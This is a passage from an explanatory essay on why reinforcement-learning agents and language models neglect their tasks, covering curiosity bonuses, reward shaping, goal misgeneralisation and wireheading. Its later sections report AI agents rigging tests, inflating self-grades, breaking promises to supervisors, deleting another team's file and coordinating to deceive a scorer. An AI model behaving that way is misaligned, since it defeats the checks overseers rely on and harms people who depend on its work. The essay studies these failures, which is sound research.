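The reachability agents beat both the agent with a prediction-error bonus and the agent with no bonus in every version, a result emphasized in the paper. But they lost about as large a share of their scores to the television as the agent that the method was meant to improve on. The agent in the last row also lost a third of its score, even though its bonus depends only on position and pictures on a screen cannot affect it. So the other agents probably lost about a third of their scores because the television covered a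 quarter of the view, and the rest because it affected their bonuses. Adding pictures also lowered the score of the agent whose comparison network was trained beforehand, from 13.8 with 3 pictures to 10.2 with 10 and 7.4 with 30.

### Subtracting the noise

Another remedy keeps the prediction error but deducts the part that the agent believes to be random. In the method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, the model makes two predictions for every pixel, the value it expects and the variance around that value. The bonus is

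$$r^{\text{bonus}}_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\Bigl[(s_{t+1,j}-\hat s_{t+1,j})^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2_{t+1,j}\Bigr]$$

where $D$ is the number of values in the image, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the predicted variance and $\eta$ is a weight. For a fair coin the squared error is 0.25 and so is the variance. With $\eta = 1$, the bonus is zero once the model has learned both.

The training rule penalises errors less where the model has predicted a high variance, but it also penalises the high variance itself. This discourages the model from predicting that everything is random, because the total penalty is lowest when it predicts noise only where there is some.

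In small grid worlds with four or six rooms, an ordinary curious agent visited far fewer places when there was a television, while the agent with the subtraction was almost unaffected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, the agent with the subtraction did better than all the other methods when the extra action brought up photographs, but worse than random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module without the photographs.

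The estimate of the noise is also least reliable in unfamiliar territory, where the agent most needs it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted variance may be wrong there. If it is too high, the agent will avoid something it could have learned, and if it is too low, the agent will treat noise as something it can learn.

The same paper also describes an unintended noisy television in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through a maze, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves and comes back. An agent trained on a prediction-error bonus drove in and out endlessly, dropping dynamite whose explosions it could not predict. Subtracting the noise from the bonus made the agent explore more of the maze, but it scored poorly. The first agent had scored well because banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car. Neither agent was rewarded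 for points, so this was luck, but it shows that removing an agent's attraction to noise does not necessarily improve its performance.

### A game that always has more to teach

All these bonuses reward something other than the task, and a good game can supply it. If a puzzle game replaced the television in the maze and opened a new level every 18 steps, each level would restart the learning-progress bonus at 0.05 and be worth about 0.40 in bonus. If the levels never ran out, the game would be worth about 2.4, three times as much as the exit, and the agent would never leave. A game with a hundred levels would keep the agent playing for 1,800 steps, and an exit reached that late would be worth practically nothing when valued from the start.

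An agent rewarded for learning progress therefore loses interest in noise, but it can still be attracted to things that are learnable and irrelevant to its task. Greater ability could shorten or prolong the distraction. A fast learner would master noughts and crosses almost at once, but it might go on improving at Go long after a weaker learner had stopped.

*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* reports a small case in which exploration distracted an agent from its task without any noise. The task was to collect good objects and avoid bad ones, and the rewards were easy to find. One agent received an exploration bonus based on its true position, which images could not distort. It sometimes ran around too much and failed to collect all the good objects. It scored 8.97, about 5% less than the 9.41 scored by an agent with no bonus.

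### Putting the task first

If the problem is that the bonus and the task reward count equally, one solution is to give them different discount factors. Burda and colleagues did this by having the agent estimate the future value of each kind of reward separately. In Montezuma's Revenge, raising the discount factor for the task reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the results, but raising the bonus's discount factor as well made them worse.

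This makes distant work more attractive without doing the same for the television. An exit 350 steps away is worth 0.03 with a discount factor of 0.99, but 0.70 with a factor of 0.999. If the television's bonus is still discounted at 0.99, the exit beats watching forever as long as the bonus is below 0.007 per step. The old limit was 0.0003. But using two discount factors can also produce something very like procrastination. Watching one more channel before leaving now lowers the exit's value by only a thousandth, or 0.0007. If the bonus is between 0.0007 and 0.007, an agent that plans afresh at every step will always prefer to leave a little later, and so will never leave.

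*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* gives the task a stricter priority. Its agent maximises the sum of both rewards, but only among the policies (ways of choosing actions) that do as well at the task as the best possible policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\text{task+bonus}}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

Here $J$ is the expected discounted reward of a policy. In the maze, spending even one step watching the television delays the exit and breaks the constraint, and the same would be true of a rich game. The agent can still follow its curiosity when doing so doesn't lower $J$, for example by choosing the more interesting of two equally short routes.

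Nobody knows the best possible score in advance, so the method trains a second policy on the task reward alone for comparison. It raises the weight on the task reward when the curious policy does worse at the task than the second policy, and lowers it when the curious policy does better. The weight would have to rise to just over 6 to pull an agent away from a television worth 5 towards an exit worth 0.82.

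In one experiment, the agent earned a point for each step it spent at a spot at the top of a map. Dots in a corridor at the bottom changed places at the start of every run. An agent with a random network distillation bonus lingered among the dots and did worse than an agent with no bonus. The constrained agent did better than both. Its weight on the task reward fell early in training, before it found the spot, and rose once it began earning points.

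The larger test covered 61 Atari games and estimated the probability that an agent with a curiosity bonus would outscore one trained on points alone. The probability was 0.49 for random network distillation, so the bonus did not help overall, and 0.65 for the constrained version of the same bonus. In the games where curiosity helps most, the constraint did not reduce its benefit. Fading out the bonus during training worked less well, and in some games, such as Carnival, the agent needed more exploration towards the end. The constraint's gains were less consistent with the bonus from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

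The constraint protects only rewards that the agent has already found. If neither policy has ever reached the exit, both score zero at the task, and the agent can watch television without violating the constraint. An agent with a hard task therefore still needs a bonus that it cannot earn by watching noise, at least until it first succeeds.

### Whether people do the same

Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, put people in a version of the maze with a television. The participants saw an image with three discs beneath it, and clicking a disc brought up another image. They had to reach any of three prize images, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, five times. The route ran through six images. At the fourth, one disc led to a set of 50 images that contained no money. From each of these, two discs led to another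 of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the route.

The experimenters made sure that, in practice, each person would find the same prize every time. Those who found 2 francs had good reason to look for something better. Those who found 4 francs knew that nothing better existed, so any further wandering meets the definition of distraction.

The 2-franc group searched longest and spent the most time among the random images, and did not search less from the second round to the fifth. The 4-franc group spent less time there, but some of its members kept going back. Not knowing the route does not seem to explain this. When asked afterwards to draw how the images were connected, 30 of the 57 participants reproduced the whole path to the prize, and at least three-quarters got each link right.

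Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted reinforcement-learning models to people's choices. A model that sought novelty, meaning images it had seldom seen, fitted better than models that sought surprise or information, or that had no curiosity bonus. By the fifth round it predicted over 60% of individual choices, compared with a third for guessing. The information-seeking model is the closest of these to learning progress, and an ideal information-seeking agent would have lost interest in the random images. In this experiment people behaved more like agents with random network distillation facing a television with many channels.

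People may be curious in different ways in different situations. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* was inspired by an earlier finding that people monitor their learning progress when they explore. *Novelty is not surprise* found that novelty best explained how people searched for a reward, but suggests that they might seek out uncertainty instead if asked to draw an accurate map.

Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the random images to endless scrolling on social media, where people keep looking for new videos despite having better things to do. The comparison is suggestive, but participants lost only time and clicks by wandering, and a penalty for delay might have sent them back to the prize sooner. On the other hand, the researchers excluded four people as inattentive because they took more than three times their group's average number of actions in the later rounds. Three of the four were in the 4-franc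 group, so the analysis may have left out some of the most distracted participants.

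## Points and side rewards that pay better than the task

An agent with no curiosity can still neglect its task if the score it learns from rewards something else more. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, a speedboat. Jack Clark wrote the account with Dario Amodei, and later said that a Claude agent looking at national parks seemed to be amusing itself.

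The agent played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems.

The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, though this is a poor comparison of skill, since the people were presumably trying to win the race. Circling earned more points than a boat can get by completing the course normally, so more training with the same score would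 have given the agent no incentive to return to the race.

A bicycle agent had behaved similarly eighteen years earlier. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius, a bicycle gets about 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then 40 metres farther away, and only the approach affected the reward.

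Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same risk for a robot footballer. If the robot earns extra points for getting the ball, those points can add up to more than it would earn by scoring goals.

### When a loop is worth more than the finish

Suppose that finishing a race pays 100 after 50 steps and ends the run, while a loop of targets pays 10 every 10 steps for as long as the agent keeps circling. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two choices are worth

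$$V_{\text{finish}} = 100 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 61, \qquad V_{\text{loop}} = 10\,(0.99^{10} + 0.99^{20} + \dots) = \frac{10 \times 0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99^{10}} \approx 95$$

so the agent circles.

A bigger prize can fix this, but how big it must be depends on the discount factor. Doubling the prize to 200 makes finishing worth 121, and the agent races. If the designer then raises the discount factor to 0.999, perhaps to help the agent plan further ahead, the loop is worth about 994 and finishing only about 190. The prize would have to be about 1,050 for the agent to race again. As with the television in the maze, giving future rewards more weight makes a repeated reward more attractive.

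With the original prize of 100, the designer cannot solve the problem by changing only how much the agent discounts future rewards, because looping is worth more than finishing at every discount factor. With a prize of 200, finishing is worth more only if the discount factor is between about 0.95 and 0.993. Below that range, the prize is too distant to outweigh targets ten steps away.

A time limit would change the behaviour. If the run stops after 500 steps and the agent doesn't discount at all, its best plan is to circle for 450 steps and then leave just in time to finish, collecting 550 points. If the prize were less than 50 points, the agent would never leave, because it could earn more by circling for the last 50 steps.

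Awarding points for each target only once would end the loop, but the designers have to notice the loop first. OpenAI suggested remedies that do not depend on spotting every such flaw. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. People could also rate its runs, and OpenAI suggested that very little feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could train on many games and infer that the goal of a race is usually to finish. That inference could go wrong too, since an agent used to games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as harmless where it matters much more. OpenAI did not report trying any of these remedies on the boat.

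### Side rewards that cancel out

Designers add side rewards for the same reason that they add curiosity bonuses, because the reward for the task itself may come too rarely to learn from. This practice is called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do it without changing which behaviour is best. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher the closer the agent is to the goal. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns a side reward of

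$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) uses a simplified bicycle problem to show how a side reward can outweigh the task. Each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives -1. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and by repeating this forever it can collect more reward than by reaching the goal.

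Now suppose the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back loses 4, because the agent also gives up the 3 it gained. Going forward and back loses 2 in total, as it did before the designer added the side rewards. Without discounting, these side rewards add up to zero over any closed loop, because the agent returns to the potential it started from.

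With discounting, the side rewards over $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \bigl[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the agent goes on for ever, the first term on the right shrinks to zero. If the run ends at a finish with a potential of zero, that term is zero as well. In both cases the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did.

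In the race, the designer could drop the targets and set the potential to minus the number of steps left, which makes it $-50$ at the start. With a discount factor of 0.99, a ten-step lap from the start earns about 4.8, and repeating the lap for ever earns 50 in total. An agent that goes straight to the finish earns the same 50 in side rewards, plus a prize worth about 61. The side rewards guide the agent towards the finish during training without making it worthwhile to stay away.

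Ng and colleagues proved that side rewards of this form never change which policies are best. They also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to side rewards of the wrong form. The curiosity bonus an agent gets from watching a television also has the wrong form, because the agent can collect it repeatedly by returning to the same spot.

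The guarantee is useful only if the designer starts with a good reward. Accounts of the boat race differ on what that reward was. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which a designer could replace with a potential that rises along the course. According to OpenAI, however, the points for targets were the game's own score, and there was no separate reward for progress. Adding a potential to that score would guarantee that circling remained the best policy. The designer would first have to write a reward for finishing, which is easy for a race but much harder for a task such as writing a fair summary of a dispute.

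### When the reward was right

An agent can also pursue the wrong thing when its designers have rewarded exactly what they wanted. The CoinRun agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. But in training, going right had earned it just as much as going for the coin, and it kept running to the right-hand end of each level even after the coin had moved.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in unfamiliar surroundings but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. To find out what the agent was pursuing, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. It had apparently learned to move right, largely regardless of the coin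 or the wall.

A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easily such an agent can appear to be doing its task. A standard agent trained with the coin at the right-hand end got it in 59.13% of levels after the coin moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends rather than any interest in coins.

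Another game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to what people usually mean by distraction. The agent explored a maze containing keys and locked chests, and earned a reward for each chest it opened. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth looking for another key. When the researchers then put in twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen, while chests remained unopened.

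Keys may have been easier to learn about than chests because the agent encountered them earlier on the way to each reward. The paper suggests that agents often learn to pursue such substitutes because they are simpler or more frequent than what the designers reward. Arghal and colleagues found that their language model also sometimes picked up a key when there was no door to open.

Judged by its own training score, the boat did better than people, while the CoinRun agent often missed the coin, its only source of reward, once the coin had been moved. Fixing the boat requires a different score, but fixing the CoinRun agent requires training levels that distinguish the coin from the right-hand wall. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Potential-based shaping would probably not have helped, because a potential that rose towards the coin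 would also have risen towards the right in every training level.

The boat could also develop the CoinRun agent's problem. If OpenAI had frozen the trained agent's parameters and then stopped awarding points for the lagoon targets, the boat would probably have kept circling, because its policy could no longer change in response to rewards.

### Whether the agents were distracted

The boat and bicycle agents did what their training rewarded, but they neglected their tasks, because a task is what people want the agent to do, whatever the score rewards. To count as distracted, an agent must also be able to do the task. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the problem of balancing the bicycle and riding it to the goal, so their method could produce an agent that did the task. OpenAI did not show the same for the boat, although finishing the course seems no harder than circling through three targets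 at the right moments. On this evidence, the bicycle agent counts as distracted, like the curious agents that could learn their maze when there was no television, and the boat agent very likely does too.

The designers had communicated the task to both agents only through the reward, and circling earned more of it. Neither agent is therefore much like a person who knows what to do and puts it off. The natural place to look for the fault is the reward, just as we would look at the commission scheme if a salesperson on commission sold customers things they didn't need.

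The CoinRun agent is a weaker case because it never showed that it had learned to seek the coin. The maze agent had shown that it could do the task by opening chests, but its attempts to collect keys from the display brought it no closer to opening another chest. It was distracted by any reasonable standard, even though it had no side reward or curiosity bonus and showed no sign of boredom.

### Cheating in current models

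A general AI would probably receive its task in words, as language-model agents already do. Such an agent can understand what people want and still aim for whatever passes the test of success. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking, also called specification gaming, as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

Cheating rates vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with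 a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between the best models may be due to chance.

How often a model cheats also depends on the circumstances, so no single percentage describes it in general. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

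Most of this behaviour differs from abandoning a task. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, according to Faisal, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The agent did free up the space, but it pursued the task too narrowly. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. All of this effort was directed at the result of the test.

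A cheating agent's actions still depend on its task, although rigging a test does not serve that task and so, on a strict reading, could count as distraction. Given a different task, the agent would look for a different weakness, and it has no reason to continue once the check passes. An agent that liked landscape photographs would look at them whatever its task was, and would still be interested in them after the check passed.

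The timing of rewards helps explain why cheating is a more likely result of training than circling. Many tasks for language models give a single reward, after a check at the end, so an agent gains nothing by circling. Suppose that passing the check earns a reward of 1, honest work takes 100 steps and rigging the check takes 10. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, honest work is worth 0.37 and cheating 0.90. With 0.999, they are worth 0.90 and 0.99. A higher discount factor makes cheating less tempting here, although it made the loop more tempting in the boat race. Even an agent that didn't discount later rewards at all would prefer to cheat if cheating passed the check more often than honest work. A designer who instead rewarded every intermediate sign of progress would risk bringing back the loop.

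User complaints give a rough idea of what happens outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, labelling 217 as reward hacking, 84 as excessive exploration and 1,566 as overeagerness. Nobody has verified the reports, and people post about what annoys them, so the counts don't measure how often agents do any of these things. The categories also don't cleanly separate distraction from other faults, since overeagerness would probably cover unrequested bug fixes like those at Google.

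## Seeking the reward signal itself

The boat in CoastRunners still had to play the game to collect its points. A more capable agent might find a way to get reward without playing. This is called wireheading, after experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner carried out on rats in the 1950s. They implanted an electrode in a reward area of each rat's brain and gave the rat a lever that delivered a small shock there. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, recounts that the rats pressed the lever without rest and would even cross an electrified grid to reach it. He adds that they lost all interest in food, water and sleep and died early, but cites no experiment for that claim.

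In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a human counterpart, a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank. You would believe the experience was real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they had done them.

The argument that a general AI would behave like the rats runs as follows:

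1. The agent wants reward.
2. A simulated success brings as much reward as a real one and costs less.
3. So an agent capable of arranging the simulation will choose it over its task.

Yampolskiy links this to entertainment by describing television, books, films and video games as ways people fool their own reward systems. But an agent that could set its reward directly would have no use for a game. By this argument, an agent would neglect its work, but games would attract it only if it could not control the reward signal itself.

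### An agent that can rewrite what it sees

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), examined the second premise with a thought experiment. Their agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner that considers every computable world it might be in, and that no real computer could run. Between the agent and the world stands a "delusion box", which can change what the agent observes:

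$$o_t = d_t(o^{e}_t)$$

Here $o^{e}_t$ is the input from the world at step $t$, $o_t$ is the input that reaches the agent, and $d_t$ is a program the agent writes. At first the box passes everything on unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked what four kinds of agent would do with the box.

A reward-seeking agent receives its reward, a number from 0 to 1, as part of what it observes. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. Its only doubt is whether the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to that, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects per step without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\,\bar r + (1-p)$, even if a world without a box would pay the maximum. So the agent will use the box, at the latest, when

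$$p > p\,\bar r + (1 - p), \qquad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 from honest work needs to be two-thirds sure before it seeks the reward signal itself, and one that averages 0.9 needs to be 91% sure. Success at work makes the agent more cautious, but enough confidence will still lead it to seek the signal as long as work earns less than the maximum reward.

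A goal-seeking agent gets a single reward of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and this reward halves with each step of delay. If reaching the real goal takes 20 steps and using a box that fakes the observations takes 5, the agent will try the box even if it thinks the chance that the box exists is only about 1 in 33,000. The threshold is this low because the reward halves at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent would have to be 86% sure that the box exists.

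A prediction-seeking agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it programs the box to show something perfectly predictable, such as a blank screen, and gets stuck watching it. A curious agent instead gets stuck watching a television that shows random images.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. Its utility is $-\rho(h)$, where $\rho(h)$ is the total prior probability of all worlds still consistent with its history $h$. Suppose worlds containing a delusion box have a combined prior probability of 0.01, and the true world is one of them, with probability 0.00001. Watching the output of a program it runs in the box can never bring the total below 0.01, because every world with a box would produce the same output. Exploring the real world can lower the total towards 0.00001, so the agent leaves the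 box alone, or at least doesn't use it consistently. Ring and Orseau argue this for the optimal version of the agent and expect one that is still learning to behave similarly.

The paper concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a general AI. Such an agent would be poorly suited to assigned work, though, because it might prefer a rich game to its task, as might an agent rewarded for learning progress.

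The other three agents use the box because each scores its own observations, which the box controls. The second premise is true of them because of how they are defined.

### Valuing the world instead of the inputs

An agent need not score its observations. Suppose an agent has to keep the plants in a greenhouse warm, and its only instrument is a thermometer. It could repair the heater, which has a 90% chance of warming the plants. Or it could hold the thermometer next to a lamp, which is certain to produce the right reading but leaves only a 5% chance that the plants are warm. An agent that values the reading chooses the lamp, by 1 to 0.9. An agent that values warm plants works out

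$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid h, a)\, U(s)$$

where $P(s \mid h, a)$ is the probability, according to its model of the world, that action $a$ will lead to state $s$ given its history $h$, and $U(s)$ is the value of that state. It chooses the heater, by 0.9 to 0.05. It still uses the thermometer, but as evidence about the plants.

Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard both proposed agents along these lines, and Tom Everitt and colleagues worked out related designs for reinforcement learning. In one, the agent uses its current reward function to judge any plan to change that function. It would give a low rating to a plan to replace "keep the plants warm" with "do nothing", because the plants would end up cold. Such an agent would also turn down Nozick's machine, since its model would predict that no novel would exist.

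The second premise is therefore false of an agent built this way, provided its model is accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes this design and argues that an agent with a bad model will run into simpler trouble first. His example is a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent's model could be accurate about everything it handles each day and wrong about the one quantity its designers care about. The designers also have to define $U$, which can be as hard as writing a good reward.

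If the agent learns its values from people, it could also raise its score by changing what people want. Hibbard (2015) proposes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the agent evaluate the world at one time using the values people hold at another. If those values come from people alive before the agent acted, it gains nothing by making later people easier to please.

Stuart Armstrong raised a different objection in *Superintelligence and wireheading*. He described an agent with separate parts that interpret evidence, suggest plans, predict their results, rate those results, and choose the plan with the highest rating. The agent as a whole values states of the world. But if the choosing part becomes very good at getting high ratings, it may learn to pick actions that cause the rating part to give inflated ratings later, or that rewire it. A commenter replied that this would happen only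 if designers trained the choosing part to raise future ratings, and that they could instead train it to make the best current decision. *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses the general problem that a part of an agent may become powerful and work against the whole.

Something like this had already happened on a small scale in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s. Eurisko looked for discoveries by changing its own rules, and gave credit to rules that contributed to good results. According to Yampolskiy, one rule arose that only searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among the rules that had proposed them. It soon had a very high rating. Lenat responded by putting the code that assigned ratings where Eurisko could not modify it.

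### Whether training makes an agent want reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, attacked the first premise in 2022. He argued that reward shapes a trained agent without becoming what the agent wants. One of the simplest training methods shows how. The agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and the training program then changes the agent's parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

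Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent chooses that action, $r$ is the reward, $b$ is an average of recent rewards and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If the reward is above average, the action becomes more likely in similar situations. The reward determines how large the change is, but the agent does not need to observe or represent it.

In Turner's example, people train an agent to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button. The training strengthens whatever led the agent to pick up rubbish. If the agent later becomes clever enough to understand the button, it still has no habit of pursuing it. If it cares about tidiness by then, it can foresee that pressing the button would turn it into an agent that presses buttons while rubbish piles up. So it leaves the button alone, much as a parent might refuse a drug that would make them stop caring about their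 children. Turner also points out that evolution selected people for spreading their genes without making that their aim.

The CoinRun agent's behaviour was clearly directed at something other than reward, but this does not rule out other agents coming to seek reward.

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's reply that reward really is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The best examples are agents that plan by predicting how much reward each course of action will bring and choosing the one that will bring the most. Such an agent uses reward to make its decisions, as Ring and Orseau's does. Turner had mainly been discussing methods that don't plan this way.

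Turner's bin-emptying agent starts with no idea what a reward is, so other motives have time to form first, but a language model has read about reward, graders and training before its reinforcement learning begins. If it happens to reason about what will score well, and then scores well, training can strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that mainly pursues the reward signal for its own sake. In an experiment at Anthropic, a model whose training had led it through increasingly serious forms of cheating altered its own reward function in far less than 1% of trials.

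Whether training reinforces reward-seeking also depends on which number the agent wants to raise. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers an agent that wants a high reward to appear in the log files. If it edits the files without changing the reward that the training program uses, the edit does not cause training to reinforce the habit. Training can reinforce a desire for the reward it does use, and an agent can usually get that reward by doing the task well.

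### Whether trained models seek it

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news stories. In one condition, each model had direct control of its reward, because it graded its own answer and received that grade as the reward. In another, it graded itself but received a reward based on its real performance. In a third, it did not grade itself.

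Africa and Ting first proved that inflating the grade is the better strategy. Suppose a false grade always pays 1, and honest work pays at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. An agent that works honestly for one step and inflates its grade ever after gets at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, while one that inflates from the start gets $1/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

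$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r_{\text{task}} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = 1 - r_{\text{task}}$$

which is above zero whatever the discount factor. Patience gives no protection here.

The results for summaries came close to this. When Llama's reward was the grade it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with an accuracy of 0.20 for the model that did not grade itself. The gap between grade and accuracy was 0.92, but it was already 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward, so much of it was ordinary overconfidence. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got 75% of its arithmetic right.

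This shows that the second premise can hold in practice, but it is weak evidence for the first. The training rule strengthens writing a high grade whenever doing so brings reward, so a model might have learned to write "1" after every summary without wanting anything. Turner could therefore accept the whole result.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing what a model seeks. It used partly trained versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training. Further training on invented articles and memos changed what these versions believed about the grader, the automatic process that scores their answers. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders wanted the task finished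 by any means. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader in both directions. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where a model could succeed by falsifying regulatory reports.

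Højmark and colleagues tested whether the models had simply become more obedient to any authority they read about. Each test presented conflicting preferences from two of four authorities (the grader, users, company leaders and a fictional European law) on a trivial matter of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the models increasingly followed the grader, while their choices between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some kinds of coding task and uncertain on others.

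Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding problems until they learned to edit the tests. After this training, the average shift towards the grader's preference on one matter of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

These results make it hard to argue that reward never becomes a target. But they come from one training run of an older model, and mostly from short tasks. Højmark and colleagues also note that their measure cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Newer models show signs of the same tendency. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5%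 of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

This behaviour looks little like that of Olds and Milner's rats. A model that seeks a grader's approval will work hard whenever the grader rewards the work, but it neglects the task when the grader rewards something else. For example, when a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, it gave an even one because a block of data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers. In most ordinary use there is no grader, so the model's behaviour depends on what it believes about who might be scoring it, and Højmark and colleagues expect it to be less reliable in those cases.

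### Whether an absorbed AI would be idle

An AI that had taken over its own reward might seem useless but harmless. Lenat's program Eurisko once ended up that way. He would leave it running overnight and often find it "dead" in the morning. Yampolskiy quotes his explanation that the program had changed its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and that it could then avoid errors by doing nothing for the rest of the night.

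Eurisko could afford to stop because nothing threatened its score. An agent that looks ahead has to consider what its developers will do. Suppose honest work pays 0.5 per step for ever, a faked signal pays 1, and the developers switch the agent off 50 steps after it starts faking. With a discount factor of 0.99,

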